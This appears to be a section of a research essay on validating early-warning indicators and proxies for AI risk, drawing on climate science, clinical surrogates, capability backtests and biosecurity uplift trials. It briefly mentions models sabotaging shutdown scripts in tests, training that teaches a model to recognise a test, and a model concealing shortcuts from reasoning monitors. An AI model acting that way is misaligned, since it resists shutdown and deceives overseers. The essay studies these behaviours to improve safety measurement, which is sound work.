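A population that collapses by chance has usually had several poor years in a row. In those years, each year's number resembles the last and the numbers stray far from their average, which is the pattern these statistics are meant to detect. The pattern is real, but it comes from selecting populations that collapsed, and it would not have helped anyone predict which population was about to collapse.

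Starting from AI incident reports has the same weakness. To find out whether models that sabotage a shutdown script in the laboratory later cause trouble in use, someone building an indicator would have to follow every model that took the test, including those that sabotaged the script and then worked for years without incident. Laboratories could keep a list of tested models with little effort, but they would have to draw it up before the outcomes occur.

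### Histories made by simulation

When real collapses are too rare to study, researchers can test an indicator on simulated ones. They know where the tipping point lies in the simulation, and can measure the false positive rate by running control simulations in which nothing tips.

Climate science has a standard set of indicators to test in this way. As a system nears a tipping point, it often recovers more slowly from small disturbances. A simple model of this is

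x(t+1) = φ · x(t) + noise

where x is the distance from the normal state and φ is the share of a disturbance that remains one step later. The variance of x is σ² / (1 − φ²), where σ² is the variance of the noise. If φ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance goes from 1.33σ² to 5.26σ², about four times as much. An observer should therefore see longer memory and wider swings before the system tips, even though the disturbances have not grown.

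Christiansen and Yang (2026), in *On the robustness of Early Warning Indicators*, looked for these indicators in full climate models with known tipping points, including those of sea ice and the Atlantic overturning circulation, the currents that carry warm water north. The results depended on choices the theory leaves open, such as how much to smooth the data and what to count as normal variability. In some cases the indicators changed significantly only after the tipping point had passed.

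This poor result in simulation is useful evidence against the indicators, because the real ocean record is shorter and noisier than a simulated one. A good result would have been weaker evidence for them, because it would have shown that they work in a world built like the model but not whether the real climate tips by the same mechanism.

A modeller could test the completion-share indicator specified earlier in this way, by simulating many histories of AI research, some in which each generation of models speeds up the next and others in which progress levels off. The modeller would then count how often the indicator crosses its 80% threshold 12 to 60 months before runaway progress. This would take few resources and show whether the threshold and window can work at all. But the modeller would have to choose how strongly each generation speeds up the next, which is the least certain link in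 the causal chain.

### Backtests of AI capability trends

AI capabilities have a short but real history, so researchers can backtest forecasts of them in the ordinary way. In one of the more careful attempts, Epoch AI compared eight trend curves. For the capabilities index, it moved the forecast origin forward from June 2024 one data point at a time. It judged the curves mainly on their errors up to six months ahead, then dropped data points one at a time to see whether the ranking held.

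A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem in text before answering) and one for all other models, performed best on three of the four measures. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. The pair is a convincing description of what happened, but using it as a backtest relies on hindsight, because a forecaster in June 2024 could not have drawn a separate line for a type of model that no company had yet released. The test also covers forecasts of at most 12 months, so it is weak evidence about five-year forecasts.

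Conclusions about which curve fits best can change quickly. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its March 2025 paper compared straight-line, exponential and hyperbolic fits to the time horizons and found that the exponential fit best by far. Thirteen months later, Epoch AI found strong evidence that the horizon was growing faster than a single exponential.

Forecasts published in advance are better evidence than any of these fits, because hindsight cannot affect them. On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted the longest time horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours. Cotra suspected that progress had sped up and gave a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. Less than two months later, when Opus 4.6's time horizon was about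 12 hours, she wrote that her software forecasts already felt much too conservative.

It will be difficult to say by how much, even though the forecast was clear and had a date. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and most of the range Cotra gave is above 16 hours.

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) backtested six methods on 38 language models and then published forecasts. Some of the methods predict a benchmark score directly from a model's release date or the computing power used to train it. Others predict an intermediate measure first, then the score from that measure. The method they used for their forecasts is of the second kind. Its intermediate measure is the model's Elo rating, which is based on people's choices between the answers of competing chatbots.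 The method predicts this rating from the model's release date, then predicts the benchmark score from the rating.

For the start of 2026, this method forecast scores of 87% for the best agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and 54% for general-purpose agents with a plain set-up. Anthropic had reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, among the best results at the time, so the higher forecast was about six points too high. Pimpale and colleagues had expected any error to be an underestimate, because their method left out gains from letting models compute for longer when they answer. Scoring the 54% forecast would require running the models of early 2026 in the plain set-up it describes, because companies announce results from carefully tuned set-ups.

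An error of six points over a year is respectable, but it is a single data point, and the benchmark was nearing its ceiling, so no forecast could have been much too high.

### The 2026 break in pretraining loss

A trend can pass every backtest and then break. Language models begin with *pretraining*, in which they learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. The *pretraining loss* measures how badly they do this on text they have not seen:

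loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that in fact came next. Lower is better. Another name for this quantity is log-perplexity.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and argued that AI developers should use this measure to set shared safety standards. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to these results for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

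A forecaster at the end of 2025 had more than three years of data showing a slow, fairly steady decline. A rolling-origin backtest over those years would have favoured a straight-line forecast at almost every step, but that forecast would then have failed within months.

The size of the break is uncertain. METR's estimate ranges from four to ten times depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the record may not correct for this. He also reports researcher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the test sample is small.

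Another, fairly ordinary explanation comes from gw (2026), who argued in *gw's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the slow years were the exception. Averaged over the whole period since 2022, the loss fell by a little under 0.05 a year, about twice the old rate and a third of the new one. The decline should then slow again once OpenAI has caught up, which it should not do if better AI tools caused the break. The current data fit both explanations, but another year of data would help to distinguish them.

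### A good trend forecast is not yet a warning

If forecasts of pretraining loss, or any other capability measure, passed their backtests and later proved accurate, a builder would know that the measure is predictable, but not whether it predicts harm. The record of pretraining loss shows how widely even two measures of capability can diverge.

Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. Techkoll reports that the loss began to fall much faster in 2026, but that neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own capability index showed a matching break in trend. Anyone who had used the loss to warn of faster progress would have missed the 2024 acceleration and might have raised a false alarm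 in 2026. The comparison is rough because the loss figures come from one company, while Epoch AI's index tracks the best model from any company.

Part of the mismatch arises because pretraining loss does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve problems and write code (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Researchers at METR have also suggested that models differ in how well they use long outputs, an ability that raises index scores but that pretraining loss does not measure.

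The step from benchmarks to real work is larger still. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The figures cover different kinds of task, so these ratios do not prove the benchmark trend wrong. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that agents do worse on messier ones. An economic or security risk that depends on what AI does in practice could arrive years later than the benchmark trend suggests, or follow a different curve.

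Harm comes even later in the causal chain, and there a backtest has no outcomes to score. Epoch AI could test its curves because new models kept providing new scores to compare them with. Loss of control has no past cases, so moving the forecast origin does not help. A capability backtest can support the early links in the chain, but the later links need other evidence.

### When a language model makes the past forecasts

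It is hard to backtest human forecasters' judgment because they cannot forget what has happened since 2020. Language models might avoid this problem, and a developer can test one on thousands of past questions in an afternoon, but the model may have seen the answers during training. When this happens, which is called *leakage*, the backtest measures recall rather than forecasting ability.

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) describes FABENCH, a system that deals with part of the problem. AI agents answer questions as of a past date and can search an archive and the live web, but only for material from before that date. In tests of agents built on eight leading models, search access improved every model, by an average of 3.4 points on a rescaled Brier score, and brought the best agents level with the prediction market consensus.

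A date filter limits what an agent can look up but not what the model learned in training, so the questions also have to concern events after the training data end. The filter can also fail. A web page may keep its original date even though someone added a paragraph a year later, and a present-day search engine may rank an old article highly because of what happened afterwards.

The choice of questions can also give answers away. If a test set built in 2026 includes "Will a given event happen before 2030?" with a known answer, that answer must be yes, because a no can't be confirmed until 2030. A model could score well on such a set by answering yes to every question with a distant deadline. Including only questions whose deadlines have passed avoids this problem. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) treats leakage across time as one of the main reasons to be careful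 with published results of this kind.

Leakage is especially problematic for indicators with long lead times. A five-year forecast whose window has closed by December 2026 must date from December 2021 or earlier. A model with no training data from after December 2021 is either several generations old, and therefore a poor forecaster, or was trained specifically for backtesting.

The cleaner solution is to train a new model with current techniques, using only text written before a chosen cut-off date. This is expensive, and the result is weaker than a leading model because there is less text to learn from. If the model forecasts badly, the builder can't easily tell whether the method failed or the model was too weak to use it. This approach also relies on correct dates. A 2019 article in a 2023 copy of a website may sit beside links to later news, and a few such pages could reveal a major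 event to the model.

Training two models would help to separate forecasting skill from recall of the answers. They should have the same design and the same amount of training text, but one model's text should stop at the end of 2021 and the other's should continue to the present. Both then answer the same questions about 2022 to 2026. The difference between their scores roughly estimates how much the newer model gains from having the answers in its training data. A builder can use this estimate to judge how far to discount the backtests of larger models that are too expensive to retrain.

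## Choosing an intermediate proxy and testing it

When a harm has no past cases to backtest against, a builder can test the indicator against an intermediate proxy that can be observed within a few years. For an AI-assisted epidemic, the proxy might be whether AI helps untrained people finish laboratory work. A builder can often show within one grant that an indicator predicts such a proxy. Showing that the proxy can stand in for the harm is much harder and requires more than a strong correlation between them.

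### What makes a proxy valid

A cancer trial that waits for deaths can take many years, while a scan can show within months whether a tumour has shrunk. Medical researchers therefore often use tumour size as a *surrogate* for survival. The statistician Ross Prentice worked out when this is legitimate in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989), and textbooks usually give his criteria as four conditions:

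1. The treatment changes the surrogate.
2. The treatment changes the final outcome.
3. The surrogate predicts the final outcome.
4. Among patients with the same surrogate reading, the treatment makes no further difference to the final outcome.

The last condition is the strict one. In symbols it is

Y ⊥ W | S

where W is the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the final outcome. For anyone who already knows S, learning W adds nothing to the prediction of Y. If a drug shrinks tumours but also damages the heart, two patients with equally small tumours have different chances of survival depending on whether they took it, and tumour size fails the test.

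With AI, the "treatment" is whatever changes between readings, such as a new model, training method or safeguard. A benchmark score would meet Prentice's last condition if any two models with the same score posed the same risk, however their developers had trained them. Few benchmarks are likely to meet it exactly. A builder who only wants a forecast can use a proxy that falls short of the condition, because a symptom can predict an illness well while circumstances stay the same. The condition matters most when people act on the proxy, for example by releasing a model because its score on a test of dangerous behaviour has fallen.

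### A heart drug that improved the proxy

In the 1980s, doctors knew that people with frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress extra beats, so many doctors prescribed them, hoping to prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs prevented deaths. It admitted only patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed, then randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo.

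Echt and colleagues reported the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991. Although the drugs had improved the proxy, 63 of the 755 patients taking them died (8.3%) over an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%).

Extra beats did correlate with death, but that did not mean suppressing them would save lives. The drugs could themselves set off fatal heart rhythms, and so affect survival without acting through the proxy. Extra beats may also have been partly a symptom of damaged heart muscle, which can kill a patient even if a drug suppresses the beats. Statisticians call this kind of reversal the *surrogate paradox*. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how it can arise in online businesses, where a change may increase short-term engagement but drive customers away in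 the long run.

An AI safety test could fail for the same reasons. Suppose a developer trains a model until it stops sabotaging shutdown scripts. The training might have taught the model to recognise the test, or removed only one symptom of a more general tendency. In either case, the sabotage rate would fall while the risk stayed the same.

### Combining several proxies

A single proxy rarely captures every route to an outcome. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, therefore combined several. Their method needs two sets of data. One comes from an experiment that shows how a treatment changed some short-term measures but is too recent to show the final outcome. The other is an older dataset with the same short-term measures and the final outcome, though not the treatment. The *surrogate index* is the final outcome one would predict from the older data for a person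 with given short-term results:

index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

Here S is the set of short-term measures and X is background information such as age. The estimated long-term effect is the average index among treated people minus the average among untreated people, after any adjustment for differences in background.

If the relationships are linear, this comes down to multiplication. Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In older records, each extra maths point goes with a graduation rate 0.5 percentage points higher, and each extra reading point with one 0.25 points higher. The estimated effect on graduation is

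4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 = 2.5 percentage points

The estimate is reliable only under three assumptions. *Unconfoundedness* means that, after adjusting for background, treated and untreated people in the experiment differ only by chance. Random assignment ensures this. *Surrogacy* is Prentice's last condition, applied to the whole set of measures. *Comparability* means that the same short-term results lead to the same average outcome in both datasets. A World Bank blog post suggests that comparability would be doubtful if Mexican social security records were used to predict the long-term results of job training in Guatemala.

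Athey and colleagues tried the method on a job-training programme for Californian welfare recipients. A randomised trial in Riverside had placed 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 in a control group, and both groups had nine years of employment records. The researchers set aside Riverside's long-term results to imitate an analyst who could not wait for them. They learned how early results relate to later ones from 13,725 people in three other places, ignoring who had received training there. The programme's true effect in Riverside was to raise the average employment rate over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points.

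| Quarters of data used | Raw effect so far (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

After a year and a half, the index estimate was close to the true effect, while the raw effect was nearly double it because the programme's early gains later faded. An early reading of the final outcome is an obvious proxy, but it was a poor one here. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of how companies handle this problem, calls this kind of proxy an "autosurrogate".

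Athey and colleagues could check their assumptions because the nine-year results existed. With six quarters of data, surrogacy held up well. Among people with the same early results, the programme made a further difference of only 0.4 points, well within what chance could produce. Comparability failed, since people in Riverside ended up with employment rates 1.1 points lower than people elsewhere with the same early results, a gap of three standard errors. The estimate was probably good anyway, because an error that affects treated and untreated people alike disappears when one average is subtracted from the other. Such an error would still matter for an AI risk indicator if its users need to know the level of risk and not just a difference.

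An analyst in the programme's second year could not have tested either assumption. Without the surrogacy assumption, the six-quarter data were compatible with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise. The estimate therefore depended heavily on that assumption, and only cases whose long-term outcomes are known can support it. Athey and colleagues therefore propose a public library of surrogate indices that have matched long-term outcomes across several studies.

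Companies that run many experiments can build such a record quickly. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used 14 days of data to predict effects at day 63 in 200 Netflix tests. The statistical conclusions from the predicted and measured effects agreed about 95% of the time. But of the changes that had a significant benefit at day 63, the index detected 79% by one count and 65% by another. Overall agreement was higher because most of the tests had no significant benefit to detect.

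*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that a surrogate index using more than a month of data matched the measured effect on 18-month revenue. Choosing whom to target by raw revenue in the first six months did not detectably outperform existing practice. There is no comparable set of completed cases for AI catastrophes, so this success supports the method more than it supports any AI proxy.

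### Emergent constraints in climate science

Climate scientists face a problem closer to that of AI forecasters, because they have only one Earth to observe and it has not yet reached the warming they want to predict. Much of their work concerns *equilibrium climate sensitivity*, the eventual rise in average surface temperature if carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubles. Climate models give very different values for it.

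An *emergent constraint* uses this disagreement. Researchers look for something observable now, such as how cloud cover varies with the seasons, that differs between models in step with their climate sensitivity. They fit a line across the models:

ŷ = a + b·x

where x is the observable quantity in a model and ŷ is the climate sensitivity that the line predicts for it. Then they measure x in the real world and read the Earth's sensitivity off the line. Schlund, Lauer and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent constraints on equilibrium climate sensitivity in CMIP5*, give the variance of the prediction error as

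σ² = s² × [1 + 1/M + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xₘ − x̄)²]

where s² measures how far the models scatter around the line, M is the number of models, xₘ is the value in model m and x̄ is the models' average. The prediction is less certain when there are few models or when the real world is far from the average model. Uncertainty in measuring the real x widens the range further. The formula also treats the models as independent, although many share code, so the true error is probably larger.

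The relationship can be a coincidence, since a researcher can search thousands of quantities in a few dozen models. But modelling centres release a new generation of models every few years, and the relationship can be tested again on those. In an early round of testing, described by Schlund and colleagues, Caldwell and colleagues (2018) examined 19 published constraints and judged only four credible on physical grounds. They also tested five of the constraints on models newer than those used to derive them, and one passed.

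Schlund and colleagues then retested eleven constraints on the next generation of climate models, CMIP6. R² fell for ten of them, meaning that the line accounted for a smaller share of the variation in climate sensitivity. The table shows four of the eleven.

| Quantity observed now | R², older models (CMIP5) | R², newer models (CMIP6) |
|---|---|---|
| How tropical low clouds' reflectivity varies with sea temperature | 0.38 | 0.12 |
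| Year-to-year variability of global temperature | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| Error in simulated rainfall over the southeast Pacific | 0.33 | below 0.01 |
| How low cloud cover over subtropical oceans varies with the seasons | 0.05 | 0.62 |

The ranges for climate sensitivity widened by 51% on average. Eight of the eleven relationships were statistically significant in the older models, but only three of those remained significant in the newer ones. Two others became significant, for a total of five, which is still well above what chance would produce.

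The constraint in the last row of the table is hard to trust despite its good result, because the relationship depends so much on which models are included. Its R² was 0.38 in the older models used to propose it, but fell to 0.05 when Schlund and colleagues added eleven more models of the same generation.

### Why one constraint failed and another survived

The failure of the temperature variability constraint is instructive because it had a theory behind it. A simple physical model predicts that

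climate sensitivity = √2 × (Q / σ) × Ψ

where Ψ measures how much global temperature varies from year to year and how long each deviation lasts, Q is the extra heating from doubled carbon dioxide, and σ is the strength of the random heating and cooling that weather causes. Ψ predicts sensitivity only if Q and σ are roughly the same in every model, or at least unrelated to sensitivity.

Williamson, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the assumptions in emergent constraints*, found that this assumption no longer held in the newer models. The correlation between σ and sensitivity was −0.09 in the older models and −0.58 in the newer ones. The more sensitive of the newer models therefore tended to have weaker random forcing, so their temperatures varied less than the theory predicted. Williamson and colleagues recovered the relationship in both generations after allowing for σ, but they could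 not use it to narrow the estimate for the real Earth because observations of σ are too uncertain.

A constraint on snow has lasted better. When snow melts, it exposes darker ground, which absorbs more sunlight and warms further. Hall and Qu showed in 2006 that climate models with a strong snow effect each spring also have a strong one under long-term warming. Thackeray and colleagues (2021) found the relationship as strong in the newest models as in earlier generations. The process is the same on both timescales, and satellites can observe it every year. The constraint also applies only to the snow effect, not to total warming, which depends on clouds and much else.

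Schlund and colleagues similarly conclude from their eleven cases that a constraint needs a physical mechanism that someone can verify independently, and that researchers should treat the constraint as evidence about the process it measures. A plausible explanation is not enough, because all eleven constraints had one. Even for the snow constraint, which has passed its tests on other models, only the real long-term warming can show whether the models share a mistake.

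Researchers often build proxies for AI risk by plotting an easy-to-run measure against a harder one for a few dozen AI models, then using the fitted line to predict the next model's result on the harder measure. Those models share methods and training data, so there are fewer independent cases than models. Reasoning models were a new generation, much as CMIP6 was for climate models, so a relationship found before 2024 needs to be tested again on them.

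### A virology benchmark as a proxy for epidemics

Biological misuse has one of the most explicit links between an AI proxy and a catastrophe. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting virus experiments.

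Most participants did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. Most of the experts' forecasts for the proxy were therefore at least five years too late. The experts may still be right about what the proxy means, but they lost most of the lead time they expected.

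Waiting until 2028 will not settle the question either. The probability of a year without an epidemic is 99.7% under the lower estimate and 98.5% under the higher one, so one such year would hardly distinguish them. At constant risk, it would take almost 250 years without an epidemic before the evidence favoured the lower estimate by 20 to 1.

There are reasons to doubt the fivefold increase. The same experts gave a median risk of 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, which is lower than the 1.5% they gave for the benchmark result. That ability is a much more direct step toward an epidemic than a high test score is, so it should have raised the estimate more. The difference is small and may be noise, and medians from a group need not be consistent with each other. The benchmark condition may also have made the experts imagine AI advancing quickly in every respect,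 in which case part of the 1.5% reflects the other advances they expected to come with the benchmark result.

Another survey provides a rough check. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 forecasters several months after o3 had met the benchmark condition. Their median for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the definition also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. These forecasters were not the same people as the first panel, and they may have expected better safeguards. The first panel had estimated that screening orders for synthetic DNA and protecting models from misuse would together cut the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%. Still, if forecasters generally believed that the benchmark result multiplied the risk by five, the median should have been higher.

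### What people can do with AI help

*Uplift* trials test the next link in the chain by comparing what people achieve with and without AI. The effect is large on computer-based tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices up to 13 hours to work on difficult biology problems, including the virology test (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026). Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert score. The AI models working alone often outscored the novices who used them.

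The advantage mostly disappeared in a physical laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI for eight weeks on tasks that model virus production. Four of the 77 with AI (5.2%) finished the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the control group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. The AI group did get further, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues monitored. Their later pooled analysis of the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

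Parry and colleagues had asked their forecasters to predict this trial's results. The median forecast was 27% success with AI and 12% without. Virologists, who know the work best, were furthest off, at 40% and 30%. After learning the result, forecasters lowered their median estimate of outbreak risk from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also estimated that a result of 25% success with AI and 5% without would raise the risk to 0.7%. These estimates make the trial a better-specified proxy than the benchmark, although the link from laboratory success to an epidemic still rests on judgment.

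How long the poor laboratory results remain useful depends on why novices failed. If they lacked practical skill, better models might change little. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through the participants' notebooks and AI conversations for the DNA assembly task. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, of whom only 12 succeeded, which suggested that they lacked skill at the bench. But only 29 had used the right DNA fragments and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41%, not 21%.

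Many of the failures began with choices AI should have been able to help with, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes 2025 models made. The trial, though good evidence about mid-2025 models, is therefore weak evidence about current ones. Of Athey and colleagues' assumptions, comparability is the doubtful one, because a model with the same benchmark score may now give more useful advice.

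Repeating the trial with each generation of models would show whether the relationship is changing. But as AI use spreads, control groups willing to work without it will become harder to find. METR's trial on a fixed research task avoided this problem by comparing a newer model with an older one. These laboratory results also don't cover trained biologists, who may need less help to become dangerous.

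### When people have a reason to move the proxy

A proxy can predict an outcome well until someone benefits from changing the proxy. Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertiser who uses clicks as a proxy for sales. In past data, people who clicked were more likely to buy. If the advertiser then writes clickbait, clicks rise but sales don't, because clickbait gets people to click without making them interested in the product.

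AI training can find such routes without anyone intending it. In October 2026, Google described a training run in which an accidental penalty on a model's written reasoning made the model mention fewer of its shortcuts. This did not show that the model took fewer shortcuts.

Pretraining loss may soon come under similar pressure. OpenAI proposes that AI companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and that each company not cross a limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss has advantages for this purpose. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Mowshowitz quotes a METR staff member who considers loss a much better basis for limits than computing power, because much of the recent progress comes from using computing power more efficiently.

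Kaplan's main objection is that a limit on loss would not cover reinforcement learning. The figures he published, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports them, compare OpenAI's loss with an internal Anthropic index of capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

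GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but very different capabilities. Loss therefore fails Prentice's last condition, because knowing how much reinforcement learning a model had still helps a lot in predicting its capabilities once its loss is known. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but is less capable than two of the others, so a loss limit between 0.876 and 0.902 would have blocked it and allowed o3.

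Anthropic competes with OpenAI and built the capability index itself, but independent evidence supports the same conclusion. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* used Epoch AI's public index to study reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35 to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies' models, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the pace of progress. It might slow progress less than that, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would have more reason to invest in other methods. Kaplan expects them to turn to reinforcement learning and thinks that could be more dangerous.

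Measurement is also a problem because each company calculates loss on its own private code, so only the slopes are comparable between companies. Kaplan adds that a developer can shift the number by changing the training mix or the test format. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), neither of OpenAI's two essays on the subject provides for outside checks, while Kaplan's post raises the possibility of placing evaluators inside the companies.

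Kaplan would combine measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and the speed-up of AI research. OpenAI's proposal also allows for measurements other than loss, so the two disagree mainly about how much to rely on loss. On current evidence, a limit should not be based on loss alone. Several measures are harder to game than one, provided that no single change in training can improve them all. Keeping some tests secret and regularly comparing their scores with those of public tests also helps. If public scores improve much faster than secret ones, developers are probably training for the public tests.

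### A checklist for accepting or rejecting a proxy

Someone other than the person who proposed the proxy should apply this checklist. Answers in the right-hand column on mechanism or new cases are reasons to reject the proxy altogether. A proxy that does badly only on side routes or incentives may still be useful for forecasting, but nobody should use it to approve a model or set a limit.

| Question | Accept if | Reject if |
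|---|---|---|
| **Mechanism:** why should the proxy lead to the harm? | An experiment or direct observation confirms the process, apart from the correlation | The only support is a correlation and a plausible story |
| **New cases:** does the relationship hold for models released after someone proposed it? | It is about as strong in at least one new generation | It weakens sharply, or depends on which models one includes |
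| **Side routes:** what could change the risk without changing the proxy? | The builder has listed these routes and measures the important ones | A large route is known and nobody measures it |
| **Comparability:** do the data that link proxy and harm describe the same kind of users, models and safeguards? | The differences are small, or the builder has tested their effect | The data come from older models or different users, and nobody has checked whether that matters |
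| **Added value:** does the proxy beat an early reading of the outcome or a simple trend? | It does so on cases outside the fit | It does no better |
| **Size of the link:** how much does a given change in the proxy change the risk? | The builder states a number in advance, and results closer to the harm change the estimate more | The number is missing, or a test score raises the estimate more than the real-world ability it represents |
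| **Incentives:** who benefits from a better reading? | Outsiders take the reading, with some tests that developers have not seen | The company that the proxy constrains measures it alone and can change the method |
| **Timing:** when does the proxy arrive? | Within the grant, and early enough before the harm for someone to act | After the renewal decision, or too late for any response |

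## Nested checks that resolve within the grant

A nested short-horizon check adds a forecast that resolves sooner while keeping the long-range one, which an intermediate proxy would replace. Some of these checks test the model or causal claim that produced the warning. Others test the people who issued it by scoring them on questions that resolve early. The two kinds of check can give different results, because people can be good forecasters and hold a false theory, or the reverse.

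### A six-hour test of a long-term projection

Climate science has a good example of testing the model. Stainforth and colleagues (2005) used thousands of home computers to run one climate model many times, changing its uncertain parameters between runs. The results varied widely in climate sensitivity, the quantity that emergent constraints are used to narrow. Rodwell, in *The benefits of a seamless approach to prediction*, gives the range as about 2 to 12 °C of warming for doubled carbon dioxide. Every run above 6 °C included a fivefold cut in the *entrainment rate*, which controls how much a rising plume of warm, moist air mixes with the air around it.

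Nobody can wait for carbon dioxide to double to find out whether that setting is realistic. But the mixing itself takes place quickly, so a badly wrong setting should spoil a weather forecast within hours. Rodwell and Palmer (2007), in *Using NWP to assess climate models*, tested this (NWP stands for numerical weather prediction). They made the same fivefold cut in the model of a European weather centre, ECMWF, and proceeded as follows:

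1. Estimate the current state of the atmosphere by combining the altered model's previous forecast with new observations.
2. Run a forecast from that state for about six hours.
3. Record how fast temperature, humidity and wind change during those hours, and how much each process, such as convection or radiation, contributes.
4. Repeat this four times a day for 31 days and average the 124 forecasts.
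5. Do the same with the unaltered model and compare the averages.

Real weather warms and cools, but over a month these changes nearly cancel. A perfect model's average change, which Rodwell and Palmer call the *systematic initial tendency*, would therefore be close to zero. A faulty model drifts the same way each time, and the next observations have to pull it back:

average correction from observations ≈ −(average drift of the forecast)

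The altered model's temperature drift, averaged over the globe without regard to sign, was 0.61 K per day, compared with 0.38 K per day for the unaltered model, and its humidity drift was 68% larger. Over the Amazon, convection heated the air more than the other processes could offset.

Testing the process directly in the first few hours exposed a fault that the altered model's overall output concealed, because errors soon begin to hide one another. By the fifth day, the altered model's rainfall over the Amazon was no worse than the unaltered model's. The altered model also passed the usual test, which compares a long simulation with the present-day climate. On that test, its errors were 39% larger than the unaltered model's, but still smaller than those of some models that Stainforth and colleagues had accepted.

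The test also takes only about 5% of the computation of a 100-year simulation. The drifts from different changes roughly add up, so modellers don't have to test every combination. For 23 parameters from an earlier study, Rodwell and Palmer estimated that 1,275 altered models could replace about 15 billion combinations.

Rodwell later wrote that the top of the 2–12 K range could be halved if the same result held for the model Stainforth and colleagues had used. Rodwell and Palmer could not draw that conclusion because they had tested a different model. They also tried turning the drifts into weights for four versions of their model. The altered version received 0.18 and the unaltered one 0.28, so applying these weights would lower the estimated probability of very high warming without ruling it out. Rejecting the altered version requires a further judgment about how much drift is too much.

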